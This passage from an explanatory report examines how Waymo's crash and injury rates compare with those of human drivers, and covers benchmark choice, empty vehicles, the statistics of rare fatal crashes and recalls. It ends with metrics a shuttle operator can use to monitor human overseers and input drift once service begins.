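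This judgement is subjective, and the companies write the reports. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed it was. Whether a car was towed is an objective test of serious damage, but it can mislead too, because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself. In Jang's data, the self-driving car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159.

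The *roads* have to match as well. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use, but their human mileage for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. They put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, about five times as high. Correcting for unreported injury crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from giving more weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's injury rate in the city is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, but the benchmark affects how much lower: 76% in the first and 90% in the second, although the two also cover different years.

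Which human drivers to compare driverless cars with depends on the question. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers shows what happens if driverless cars replace driving as it is now. It doesn't show whether driverless cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, and nobody records how many miles such people drive. Comparing them with newer human-driven cars is a partial test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

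Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang compared how often crashes caused an injury and found that counting only occupied driverless cars removed about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, and that this measure doesn't depend on whether anyone is in its car.

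None of these sources is fully independent. Insurers fund the institute where Teoh and colleagues work, and insurers have good reason to want accurate crash rates. But their study takes its mileage from Waymo, and two of the three researchers had co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. The study was also awaiting peer review. However, Waymo files its crash reports under a federal order and publishes the data behind its own figures, so others can repeat the calculation.

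### Frequent harms and rare ones

Crash records are good evidence about common crashes but not about rare ones, as the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study show. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had the lower crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
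| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The overall reduction is clear, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to draw a conclusion from. Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover more driving, 271.3 million miles, and include 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. They also show 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

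The zero fatal crashes in the table are weak evidence that the fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. The human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a rate below the human one. At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one for a statistically clear difference. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test this, and doesn't report fatal crashes separately.

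An average also hides faults that appear only in certain places. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a Waymo recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Cars with this fault can have an excellent crash rate as long as they don't encounter a closed ramp. Waymo also combines the miles of all its software versions, so a new fault would take a while to show in the totals.

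One company's safety record also doesn't apply to another company. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's record reflects both its cars and the remote staff they can call on for help. A shuttle company that bought the same cars but employed too few remote staff couldn't expect the same results.

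### Measures to watch in service

Once the shuttles are running, the company can track a few measures that change sooner than the crash rate, but each is easy to misinterpret.

| Measure | Misleading reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The machine is safe | Operators have stopped checking |
| Faster responses | Operators have improved | They approve without reading |
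| Fewer reported near misses | The streets are safer | People have stopped reporting them |
| No drift in the inputs | The model is still accurate | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |
| Good scores in manual tests | Operators could take over at any time | They knew the test was coming |

The override rate means little unless the company also knows whether the overrides were right. Suppose two operators each handle 1,000 requests, of which 40 contain an error. One rejects 30 requests, 24 of them rightly. The other rejects only 5, all rightly. The second operator's rejections are more accurate, but the second operator misses 35 errors, while the first misses 16. To estimate how many errors each operator misses, the company has to check a random sample of approvals as well as the rejections. It should sample several hundred approvals per operator, because 100 would contain only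 about two errors for the first and four for the second.

Planted errors measure the same thing more cheaply, but monthly results vary by chance. A team whose average catch rate stays at 75% will catch 12 or fewer of 20 planted errors in about one month in ten. The company should decide beforehand what result calls for action, such as two bad months in a row, or it may retrain people whose performance hasn't changed.

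The company should watch the slowest responses and the unanswered requests, as it did when setting the time limit for handovers. If the median response time falls from 4 seconds to 3 while the slowest 1% rise from 13 seconds to 25, more shuttles will end up waiting in bad places.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they give earlier warning, provided that the shuttles record them automatically. The company could count every time a shuttle comes within 1.5 seconds of hitting something, and divide by the distance driven. A new sensor that detects more cyclists will raise the count even if the danger hasn't changed. The company also has to check that the near misses resemble the collisions it fears, because a thousand close passes of parked cars are weak evidence of the risk to children who run into the road.

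*Drift* is a gradual change in the inputs a model receives, such as more night-time pictures as winter approaches. The company should compare each week's inputs with the data used to test the model. Comparing them with the previous week's would miss a slow change, just as a moving average missed the shuttle with the faulty camera. Estimates can become inaccurate even if the inputs don't change. If the city hires a faster towing company, the vans, streets and times of day look the same as before, but the rule now overestimates how long blockages last. The company would discover this only by comparing the rule's estimates with actual clearance times.

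The company can measure manual performance by having operators plan detours without the agent and drive a shuttle from the desk on a closed course. It needs to test them before launch, because it can't collect a baseline afterwards, and then compare each operator's later results with their own baseline. Some later tests should be unannounced and in the middle of a quiet shift, when operators would be least prepared for a real request to take over.
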